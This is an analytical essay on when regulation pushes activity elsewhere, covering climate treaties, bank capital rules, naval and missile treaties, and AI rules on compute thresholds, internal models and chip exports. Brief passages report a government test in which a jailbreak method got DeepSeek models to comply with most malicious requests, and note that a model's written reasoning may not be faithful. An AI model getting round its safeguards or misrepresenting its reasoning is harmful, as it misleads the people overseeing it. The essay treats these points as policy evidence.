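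Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) estimated that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries only, cut domestic emissions in the countries with limits by about 7 percent but did not reduce their carbon footprints, which also count the emissions from making imported goods. If that is right, emissions from imports offset roughly the whole domestic cut. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of China's rapid export growth in the same years, although Aichele and Felbermayr used statistical methods meant to do so.

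An AI developer could probably move abroad more easily than a steelmaker. It can rent computing power in another country and send the finished model home over the internet. But the largest training runs need huge amounts of electricity and many thousands of scarce chips, and few places can offer both at short notice.

Research laboratories may be a closer comparison than factories. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. Scientists could still use private money for newer lines. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012) estimated the effect by comparing papers that built on the main stem-cell discoveries with papers that built on discoveries in RNA interference, a field of about the same age that the policy did not affect. American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 percent below the level they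 would have expected without the policy.

Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Research then recovered, mainly at elite American universities and among Americans who worked with foreign partners. Some scientists emigrated. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell researcher in San Francisco, announced his move to Cambridge in July 2001, before Bush had made his decision. Others took part in research abroad by collaborating from home. The study measures how far the United States fell behind, but not how much extra research other countries did as a result, so it gives no leakage rate. It does suggest that displacement can be temporary if a rule leaves other sources of money open.

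The American pause on gain-of-function research is less informative, because nobody seems to have measured whether it pushed research abroad. From October 2014 to December 2017, the government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. People sometimes cite American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan as an example of research that moved, but the National Institutes of Health had awarded that grant several months before the pause, and decided in 2016 that the planned experiments fell outside it. Critics dispute that decision. Even if they are right, the project was already under way when the pause began, so it is not evidence that the pause pushed research abroad.

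### When exempt competitors fill the gap

Foreign companies can also expand without anyone relocating. The best measurement of this comes from British banking. Between 1998 and 2007, British regulators set a separate capital requirement for each bank. This was the minimum share of its risk-weighted loans and other assets that the bank had to fund with capital, such as shareholders' money. The requirements ranged from 8 to 23 percent. Capital costs a bank more than deposits do, so banks lent less when their requirements went up. But British branches of foreign banks followed their home countries' rules, which typically required a flat 8 percent.

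Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, found that these branches replaced about a third of the lending that tighter capital requirements removed. Comparing the two groups' lending directly would be misleading, because an economic boom makes regulated and exempt banks lend more at the same time. They therefore used changes in capital requirements to isolate the part of the fall in regulated lending that regulators had caused, and then measured how each foreign branch responded when regulated banks serving the same industries cut back.

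This method works only if the regulators' decisions had no other connection to lending by foreign branches. Aiyar and colleagues argue that this condition holds because regulators looked mainly at how a bank was organised and how it reported its affairs. In the data, a rise in a bank's bad loans did not predict a change in its requirement.

With a leakage rate of a third, the lending that moved would have to become more than three times as risky for the rule to backfire, even if the rule did nothing to make the remaining loans safer. That seems unlikely for foreign banks that also had to meet a minimum requirement. Basel III, a later set of international banking rules, addresses this gap. When one country raises the part of its capital requirement meant to restrain lending booms, other countries' supervisors are supposed to apply the same increase, up to a limit, to their own banks' loans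 in that country.

AI customers can change suppliers faster than most borrowers can. A programmer can switch to a foreign model in minutes, whereas a small business that wants a new loan needs a lender with enough local knowledge to judge it. If a rule applied only to domestic developers, foreign ones might therefore replace more than a third of the lost business. A rule covering every model sold in the country avoids this, because foreign models have to meet the same standard.

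Rivals can also pick up the inputs that regulated companies no longer buy. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, model this for fossil fuels. When one country burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Simplifying their notation, the leakage rate is

(1 − θ)e / (ψ + (1 − θ)e),

where θ is the regulating country's share of world demand, e measures how strongly buyers respond to the price, and ψ measures how strongly producers do. For a country with a quarter of world demand, and with both e and ψ equal to 1, leakage is 43 percent. If producers can't change their output at all, ψ is zero and leakage is 100 percent, since everything that one country stops buying goes to someone else.

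The formula suggests high leakage for AI chips in the short run. New chip factories take years to build, so if one country's developers bought fewer chips, manufacturers would probably sell the rest elsewhere, unless export controls prevented it. But the danger would not necessarily move with the chips, since a foreign buyer might use them for something like weather forecasting.

### When other governments do less

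Governments can also respond to each other's rules. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) examines what happens when one country cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. If the countries don't negotiate, the others cut less, because in the model each further tonne does less harm when there is less pollution. Total emissions still fall, but by less than the leader's extra cut. *Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004) gives an example with five countries. The leader raises its cut from 30 units to 40, and the other four each lower theirs from 47 to 46. The total cut rises from 218 to 224, which is 6 units instead of 10, so the leakage rate is 40 percent.

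Hoel found that the result can reverse if negotiations follow. Once the leader has promised to cut its emissions, other countries will benefit from those cuts even if the talks fail, so they have less reason to make concessions.

An example with invented numbers shows how the total can fall. Suppose country A gains 5 from each unit of emissions that either country cuts, country B gains 20, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. Without an agreement, each country cuts until the last unit costs as much as it gains from that unit. If they negotiate, assume that neither pays the other and that they reach the Nash bargaining solution, which is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains relative to having no agreement.

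| | Cut by A | Cut by B | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| No agreement, but A doubles its cut alone | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Agreement | 12.9 | 32.6 | 45.5 |
| Agreement after A has committed to doubling its cut | 14.6 | 30.4 | 45.0 |

A's early commitment leaves B 100 better off and A 12.5 worse off if the talks fail. B can therefore hold out for an agreement in which A cuts more and B cuts less. The total emissions cut falls from 45.5 to 45.0, a loss of only about 1 percent. This loss depends on A gaining less than B from lower emissions. If both gained equally, an early commitment would slightly raise the total cut.

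The greater danger is that the talks fail. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, study countries that don't know each other's costs, and find that an early commitment lowers the chance of an efficient agreement because it leaves less to gain from one. But it also insures against failure. In the example, if the talks have an 80 percent chance of success either way, committing early raises the expected total cut from 41.4 to 42.0. Committing early lowers the expected cut only if it reduces the chance of success to below about 76 percent.

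Sturm and Weimann tested whether people follow a good example, as politicians often hope. They had 120 economics students play a climate game for money in groups of five over ten rounds. In half of the groups, one player chose first and the others saw that choice before making their own. In theory, a selfish leader should cut less, 18 units instead of 30 in the basic version, because the others will make up some of the difference. Most leaders instead began close to the level that was best for the whole group, around 80, and most followers took advantage of them. The players were anonymous and the game was short, so followers had less reputation to protect than governments do.

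Followers may respond better if they learn something from the leader's action. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, shows that a country that privately learns that cutting emissions is cheap can prove it by making large cuts, and others with similar costs may then cut more too. However, the country most likely to go first is the one most optimistic about being followed, so it is likely to be disappointed. New technology can have a similar effect. Golombek and Hoel, in *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers*, find that cuts in some countries need not raise emissions elsewhere once clean technology spreads between them. Buchholz and Eichenseer (2017), in *Advantageous Leadership in Public Good Provision*, show that leadership can raise the total effort even if the technology does not spread, because a country that acts first has more reason to adopt cheaper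 methods.

In the model in *A Good Opening*, moderate emission cuts by rich countries spread enough clean technology to lower emissions elsewhere, but under more ambitious cuts, the fall in fossil fuel prices outweighs this benefit. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, add that emission cuts change incomes through trade, which affects how much other countries are willing to spend on the environment.

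Schwerhoff and colleagues compare three ways in which leadership can raise emissions abroad with six in which it can lower them, including better technology, lessons from the leader's mistakes and a wish to reciprocate. They conclude that the helpful reactions may well outweigh leakage. But they say most of the effects are difficult to quantify, so their comparison gives reason to doubt confident predictions of backfire but doesn't measure the net effect.

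It is also doubtful that Hoel's reason for free-riding applies to AI catastrophes. In his model, a country's own effort is worth less when others do more. The main version of the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives each competing developer an independent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone. If one country has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, and another lowers its own chance from 20 to 10 percent, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 40 to 45 percent. If the first country's chance is only 10 percent, the same improvement raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 72 to 81 percent. Safety in one country makes safety in the other more valuable, so even a selfish government would have more reason to regulate after its neighbour has done so.

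Jensen and colleagues note that countries may still regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals, which is a different motive from free-riding. A government that wants its companies to win may see a neighbour's strict law as a commercial opportunity, however dangerous it thinks the technology is.

### When strict rules spread

A strict national rule can also raise standards abroad. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car emission standards. Carmakers had to build cleaner cars to sell in California. They then had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere, and other states adopted California's standards.

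The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a similar pattern, the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide. She lists five conditions for it. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, it must be impractical or too expensive for companies to make separate versions of a product for the strict market and for everyone else.

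In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this reasoning to the draft AI Act. They expected that large American technology companies would adopt some of its requirements worldwide, particularly those for systems the Act classes as high-risk, and that some foreign governments would copy parts of it. They wrote before the EU added most of its rules for general-purpose models, so their forecast barely covers frontier developers specifically.

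How much EU rules affect frontier models elsewhere depends largely on whether a company can separate its European business from the rest. Training is too expensive to repeat for one market, so a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the EU has also tested the model it sells in the United States. But it can easily turn off a feature for European users, or give a document to European regulators alone. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes safety commitments. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures are weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because several of these companies had published safety frameworks before the AI Act became law.

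A government that copies another's law may not end up with a stricter law than it would have written itself. California's example may have made New York's frontier AI law easier to pass, but it also influenced how strict the final version was.

The protection of the ozone layer is the best-known case of national action that led to a common rule. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer. Canada, Norway and Sweden imposed similar bans, while the European Community made only modest cuts. The American ban cost little because there were cheap substitutes for CFCs in aerosols. But it did not cover refrigeration and other uses, and world production of CFCs began to rise again in the early 1980s.

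The American ban was followed by an international agreement, although Hoel's argument might suggest that the ban would prevent one. In 1986, an American industry group supported international limits, partly because its members feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them and leave their foreign competitors free. A year later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out and provided money to help poorer countries comply. Every country eventually joined.

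The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. A producer could no longer avoid the limits by moving to such a country and selling back to members, and a country that refused to join lost access to members' supplies. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this made joining worthwhile for each country once enough others had joined. The early national bans seem to have helped by creating an industry that wanted a common rule, but the trade restrictions were much of the reason the rule became universal. CFCs were also an unusually easy case because a few large chemical companies made most of them and expected to sell the substitutes.

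### AI products and AI training in Europe

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The company restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and controls.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected programmers. In a 2023 analysis, they compared the work that more than 8,000 developers in Italy and other European countries published on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose, so some Italians evidently kept using ChatGPT. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced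 ones became less productive at routine tasks.

People in Italy therefore got around the ban by using a service abroad, which required neither them nor the company to move. A rule about sale is much harder to enforce against individuals than against one large supplier. But the studies measure what happened to programmers, so they can't show whether the ban changed how OpenAI trained its models, and a month would have been too short for that anyway.

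Since then, several companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU. Apple released Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024 and on European iPhones about five months later. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, with fewer features than in the United States. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, does not let people or companies based in the EU use the models directly, but it does let them use products that others build with the models.

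These cases show that companies can treat Europe as a separate market when a rule affects features or user data, which weakens the case for a Brussels effect in those areas. But none of them is good evidence about safety rules. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and privacy regulators had objected to Meta's assistant. Most of the delays also ended within months.

However, a national ban can have effects well beyond the country that imposes it. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people. Within days, the social network X said it had stopped Grok's account on the platform from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This restriction applied to users everywhere. X also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. Regulators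 in several larger markets were also investigating, so the two bans were probably not the only reason for these changes.

There is little data on AI developers moving between countries. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that close to 30 percent of the European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Those moves came before the AI Act, and many of the companies were looking for investors and a larger market. Europe also had little frontier training that could move elsewhere. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. The best-known European developer, Mistral, has kept its headquarters in Paris.

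The European evidence is therefore mostly about where companies sell AI, but the risk from frontier training depends on where and how they build it. A strict limit on training in the United States or China would be a far better test of whether developers move, but neither country has imposed one. A product delay in Europe may not affect training. Meta had already trained the Llama 4 models it withheld from Europeans, and anyone outside the EU who accepted the licence could still download them.

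## When rules cover some activities and leave out others

A developer can often escape a rule without leaving the country by pursuing the same advantage in a way the rule does not cover. Economists call this substitution.

Suppose a company wants 10 units of extra capability. Each unit costs $1 million if the company trains larger models and $1.5 million if it lets its existing models compute for longer when people use them, so it trains larger models. A rule then adds $1 million to the cost of each unit gained through training, and the company switches to longer computing because it is now cheaper. If each unit gained through training carries a risk of 1, total risk falls from 10 to 8 when a unit gained through longer computing carries a risk of 0.8, but rises to 15 when it carries a risk of 1.5. A rule that added only $300,000 per unit would not cause a switch, and the company would probably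 comply.

Here the leakage rate is 100 percent, so the rule backfires if the substitute is more dangerous than what it replaces. In practice the substitute usually works less well, and some of the activity stops altogether.

Arms control has the best-documented cases, because governments counted each other's weapons carefully.

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning fleets of huge new battleships. In February 1922, they joined France and Italy in signing the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships and battle cruisers, together called capital ships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of them and Japan 315,000. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It only capped each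 cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8 inches.

Navies promptly began building cruisers of exactly that size. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) reports that by 1927 the British Empire was building 13 of these heavy cruisers and Japan was building or planning eight. The United States had started only two of the eight that Congress had approved. A conference in Geneva that summer tried to limit cruisers and failed, partly because Britain wanted at least 70 of them, with twice the total tonnage American admirals had recommended. By February 1929, the American programme had grown to 33 cruisers, 23 of them heavy (Braisted, 1991).

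Competition moved to cruisers after the Washington treaty, but on a much smaller scale than the competition the treaty stopped. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the three largest navies gave up about 1.78 million tons of capital ships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then limited heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, or about 435,000 tons in all. Even if none of those cruisers would have existed without the Washington treaty, they replaced only about a quarter of the lost tonnage. The share would be closer to half if we excluded the old battleships that the navies would soon have retired anyway. On these figures, the Washington treaty would have backfired only if a ton of cruiser was at least twice as dangerous as a ton of battleship.

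It is also doubtful that the treaty created the heavy cruiser, although *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), a U.S. Naval Institute article, credited the conference with doing so. According to the reference article *Treaty Cruiser*, the US Navy had already spent two years designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. Norman Friedman's *British Cruisers* reports that the Navy's General Board asked for thirty such ships over three years in 1920. The government was unenthusiastic, and even a plan for five failed in 1921. So the admirals wanted the substitute before the treaty but couldn't get the money for it. Once the treaty had stopped battleship building, cruisers were the most powerful ships a navy could still add freely, and every navy built them to the size limit.

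Historians mostly accept that the treaty redirected the competition, but disagree about how much it mattered. In a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), John H. Maurer finds "considerable merit" in the claim that the agreement spurred the building of uncontrolled ships. But he rejects political scientist Bruce Berkowitz's view that battleship building would have stopped without a treaty because voters would not pay for it. Britain had reluctantly decided to build again if the talks failed, and President Harding privately intended to race. Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1995) gives Berkowitz some support by treating the wish to save money as a main reason for the conference. If tight budgets would have stopped the battleships anyway, the treaty prevented less than the tonnage suggests.

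Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*, concludes that the breakdown of the naval treaties showed how vulnerable arms limits are when they leave out some countries or technologies. He also credits the treaties with letting Britain give up its naval supremacy to the United States with little friction. This mattered because British leaders had feared a repeat of their naval race with Germany before 1914.

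Cruisers were less powerful than the ships they replaced, but aircraft carriers turned out to be more powerful. The treaty limited total carrier tonnage but let each large navy convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, Ernest May recalls that the political scientist Hedley Bull cited carriers and submarines as examples when warning nuclear negotiators about unintended consequences. The three navies would surely have developed carriers without the treaty, since all of them were already experimenting with them. But hardly anyone in 1922 knew that carriers would replace the battleship, so the negotiators could not have judged how dangerous the substitute would be.

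### Missile launchers and warheads

Bull's warning concerned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. In May 1972, the two countries signed a five-year interim agreement that banned building new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and capped the number of launchers in submarines. It did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and both countries were developing missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as MIRVs.

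During the 1970s, the United States replaced 550 of its land-based missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, and 496 submarine missiles with the Poseidon, which usually carried about ten. The number of launchers stayed the same, but the number of separate targets these missiles could hit rose from 1,046 to about 6,600. American officials estimated that between 1972 and the start of 1979, the number of American strategic warheads, including those on bombers, rose from about 5,700 to 9,200, while the Soviet number rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

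The extra warheads were arguably more dangerous than extra launchers would have been, because they can give an advantage to whoever shoots first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires everything can destroy only 500 silos and has nothing left. If every missile has three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Each side then has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its own missiles. This incentive is much weaker for missiles on submarines, which are hard to find.

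But SALT did not cause the American MIRV programme, which began in the mid-1960s. The United States first tested MIRVs in flight in 1968 and deployed them in 1970. In *Making the MIRV* (1975), Ted Greenwood traces the weapon to several offices and services that each had their own reason to want it. One official reason was to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also signed in 1972, strictly limited. The Soviet Union also began developing its MIRVs before the agreement but deployed them only afterwards.

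In April 1970, the United States proposed a ban on MIRVs that required inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union proposed one that allowed testing. Each side could predict that the other would refuse. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), John D. Maurer argues that the Nixon administration intended to limit the number of launchers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, and move the competition towards technology, where the United States was ahead. Henry Kissinger, who led much of the negotiation, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

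The agreement therefore failed to stop a dangerous substitute, but that does not mean it created one. It may even have reduced the eventual number of warheads, because the Soviet Union had been adding well over a hundred land-based launchers a year and could later have put MIRVs on those too. Showing that the agreement backfired would require evidence that the freeze made one side deploy MIRVs sooner or in larger numbers. That is hard to argue for the United States, given the early American dates.

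### Training compute as a proxy for danger

AI laws that use a threshold of training compute have a similar gap. They treat the computing power used to train a model as a proxy for what it can do, but a developer can improve a model in at least three ways that this measure misses or counts only in part.

The simplest way to stay below a computing threshold is to train more efficiently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a company could build it without reaching the American threshold. The paper's range of plausible rates puts the figure between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that many of the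 gains appear mainly in very large models, so smaller developers may benefit less.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024. The model performed about as well as the leading American general models of a few months earlier. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each one. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

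A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to train several small models. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several math and coding tests. California's law doesn't count the computing power used to train the stronger model towards the smaller one's total. New York's legislature had tried to close this gap in the bill it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

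The remaining way is to give a finished model more computing power each time someone uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem before they answer and do better on many tasks when they have longer to think. A model's training compute is a poor guide to what it can do with a hundred times the usual thinking time, or when hundreds of copies work together.

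Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that make the threshold hard to apply, such as whether a company should count the computing power it used to write synthetic training data or run a failed experiment. Two states might answer differently, so the same model could be above the threshold in one and below it in the other. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies might exploit such ambiguities to keep models just below a threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count the computing power used to produce most synthetic data. California and New York count later rounds of training as well as the first, but none of the three counts the computing power used to answer users.

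This doesn't show that compute thresholds have changed how companies build models. OpenAI released the first o1 models in September 2024, before any of the current thresholds took effect, and developers everywhere want to save computing power because it is expensive. As with the MIRV, the substitute was already being developed. By the middle of 2025, a year after the EU adopted its threshold, the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, so the threshold evidently did not keep developers below it. A better test would be to look for an unusual cluster of models just under a threshold, but there is no good evidence of one so far.

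If developers did switch, the effect on risk would depend on which substitute they chose. A small distilled model may be harder to control than a large one, because a criminal who obtains a copy can run it on cheap equipment. A model that depends on long thinking is easier to control, because a thief would need many chips to get the best out of it, and the company that runs it can see who is buying unusual amounts of computing time. The developer may also get some warning of what the model is about to do from its written reasoning, although that reasoning is not always a faithful record.

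### Models that stay inside the company

Most of the duties the EU places on AI companies begin only when a company releases a model, as does California's requirement to report on each new frontier model. If these duties cause enough delay, a company may keep the model to itself and use it to write code, run experiments and train the next model.

This loophole mattered little when a model was worth little to a company until customers paid for it. It matters more as models get better at AI research, because a company can then benefit from a model it never sells. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that a company could use such models to automate much of its research and pull far ahead without outsiders noticing.

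If a company keeps a model internal, the public can't misuse it and the company can shut it down without cutting off customers. But the model may have access to the company's source code, its security systems and the training of the model's successors, and fewer outsiders will test it. A release duty could therefore lower the risk of misuse by strangers and raise the risk of a failure inside the company. Withholding a model is probably safer if it is mainly good at giving dangerous instructions to amateurs, but the company's own network may be the worst place for a model that is mainly good at acting on its own.

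Companies may also hold a model back for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as when it is unfinished or too expensive to offer widely. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model with that ability for several months. A gap between internal use and release is therefore not evidence that a release duty caused it.

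Large developers must send summaries of internal risks to California and New York, which partly closes this gap. But this duty does not require them to apply the same tests or safeguards to internal models as to released ones, so they still have some incentive to wait.

### Export controls on chips

American controls on AI chips are the largest case of restricting one input to AI and leaving the others free. Their main purpose is to limit Chinese military power and keep an American lead, but some people also defend them as a way to gain time for safety. They took effect in October 2022 and covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections between chips.

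Nvidia responded within months by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year later, the United States changed the limits to cover those chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with only about 15 percent of the computing speed of its H100 but faster memory. Fast memory matters most when a model is answering users, so the H20 was well suited to the reasoning models that soon became popular. The government had restricted training more effectively than use, while use was becoming more important. It required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and a few months later agreed to let sales resume.

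The best evidence that scarcity sped up Chinese efficiency work comes from DeepSeek. It trained its V3 model on H800 chips, whose connections ran at less than half the speed of the H100's. In a 2025 paper, its engineers described how they designed the model around this limit, for example by restricting how often different groups of chips had to exchange data. They might have skipped some of that work if they could have bought better chips.

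Chinese hardware also shows signs of faster progress. In 2025, Huawei began selling a system that links 384 of its own chips and outperforms a 72-chip Nvidia system in total computing speed, though it uses about four times as much electricity. In January 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had strengthened Chinese competitors. He is not a neutral judge, because Nvidia loses sales under the controls.

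Chinese developers have given some of the strongest evidence on the other side. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to using less training compute than the leading American developers. Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

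Chinese-made chips have not filled the gap either. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to training on Nvidia's.

Both sides could be right, because scarcity can make a developer more efficient and still leave it worse off. If controls cut a developer's computing power to a third and the shortage makes it 50 percent more efficient, it can do half as much as before. Its efficiency would have to triple to make up for the loss, and no one has shown that scarcity causes a gain that large. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the normal decline in training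 costs. He supports the controls, and his company competes with DeepSeek, but the trend he described also appears in independent estimates such as Ho's.

The effect on domestic chips is harder to judge. China set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, so this substitute was also planned before the controls. But the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have rejected, and those sales help chipmakers improve. In 2025, the Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying the H20 even when the United States allowed it. If China eventually makes competitive chips in large numbers, the controls may have held Chinese developers back for several years and then left the United States with less influence over them.

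Smuggling makes it hard to measure how scarce chips were. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

The effect on safety also depends on whether the resulting models are more dangerous. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common method for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download and modify. These facts suggest that its models are more dangerous than American models of similar capability. But the controls would have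 backfired only if they had led to more such models, or more capable ones, and most of the evidence suggests that they slowed Chinese developers overall.

### Acting before the rule arrives

Activity can also move in time. If a government announces a rule years in advance, people may do as much of the regulated activity as they can before the rule takes effect.

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn made this argument about fossil fuels in 2008 and later called it the green paradox. The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel now or leave it in the ground to sell later. The owner will wait only if the later profit, after allowing for interest, is higher. If a barrel would bring a profit of $50 today or $90 in ten years, and interest is 5 percent a year, the later profit is worth about $55 today, so the owner waits.

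| Tax per barrel | Profit from selling now | Today's value of selling in ten years | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $55 | Wait |
| $20, starting in ten years | $50 | $43 | Sell now |
| $20, starting today | $30 | $43 | Wait |

A tax that starts later makes an oil owner sell sooner, unlike a tax of the same size that starts today. Sinn concluded that climate policies that become stricter over time can speed up global warming. Critics reply that drilling new wells takes years, and that a high enough tax leaves some oil in the ground for good. Emissions can therefore rise in the early years while total damage falls.

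Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf (2014) tested the idea on a 1990 American law that limited sulphur pollution from power plants starting in 1995. Coal prices fell after the announcement, as Sinn's argument predicts. But power plants did not burn more high-sulphur coal before 1995, partly because other regulations and market conditions prevented it.

Landowners in North Carolina responded more strongly. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees, and under the Endangered Species Act a landowner who has the birds may lose the right to cut the trees around them. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) used data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots. The closer a plot was to known woodpecker colonies, the more likely its owner was to cut the trees, and the younger the trees were when cut.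 Owners were apparently cutting their trees before they grew old enough to attract the birds. Daowei Zhang (2004) found that owners were 25 percent more likely to cut their forest if they knew or believed woodpeckers were within a mile.

These studies show that the law led landowners to destroy some of the habitat it was meant to protect. They don't show that woodpeckers would have been better off without the law, because it also protected existing colonies and the birds on public land. In 1995, the government began offering landowners in the region an agreement that if they improved the habitat on their land and more birds came, they would face no additional restrictions. This removed much of the reason to cut timber early. The species later recovered enough for the government to move it from endangered to threatened in 2024.

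The closest parallel in AI is chip purchases. In August 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American controls, which came two months later. Chinese chipmakers also bought unusually large amounts of foreign equipment before Dutch and Japanese restrictions took effect. Buying early weakens a control, but it speeds up equipment purchases more than the dangerous work.

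There is much less evidence that developers have rushed out models to avoid safety rules. The EU gave them a reason to do so by allowing providers two more years to comply for general-purpose models already on the market by August 2, 2025. Yet Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. If either company had cared much about the extra time, it could probably have released its model a week earlier. The duties may have been too mild to be worth avoiding. A strict cap on training would be a stronger test, since a company expecting one could try to finish its largest training run before the cap began.

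### Regulating the developer as a whole

One way to reduce switching is to apply the rules to the company instead of to particular models. Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose regulating a developer once it spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would then have to report regularly on dangerous capabilities in any of its models, released or not. It could not avoid these rules by moving computing power from training to use, splitting a task among small models or keeping a model for internal use.

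This approach also covers risks that do not come from a single model, such as a company protecting its research secrets badly or failing to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety tests. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, a company uses a model internally to trade on financial markets, and the danger depends partly on the company's other systems and staff.

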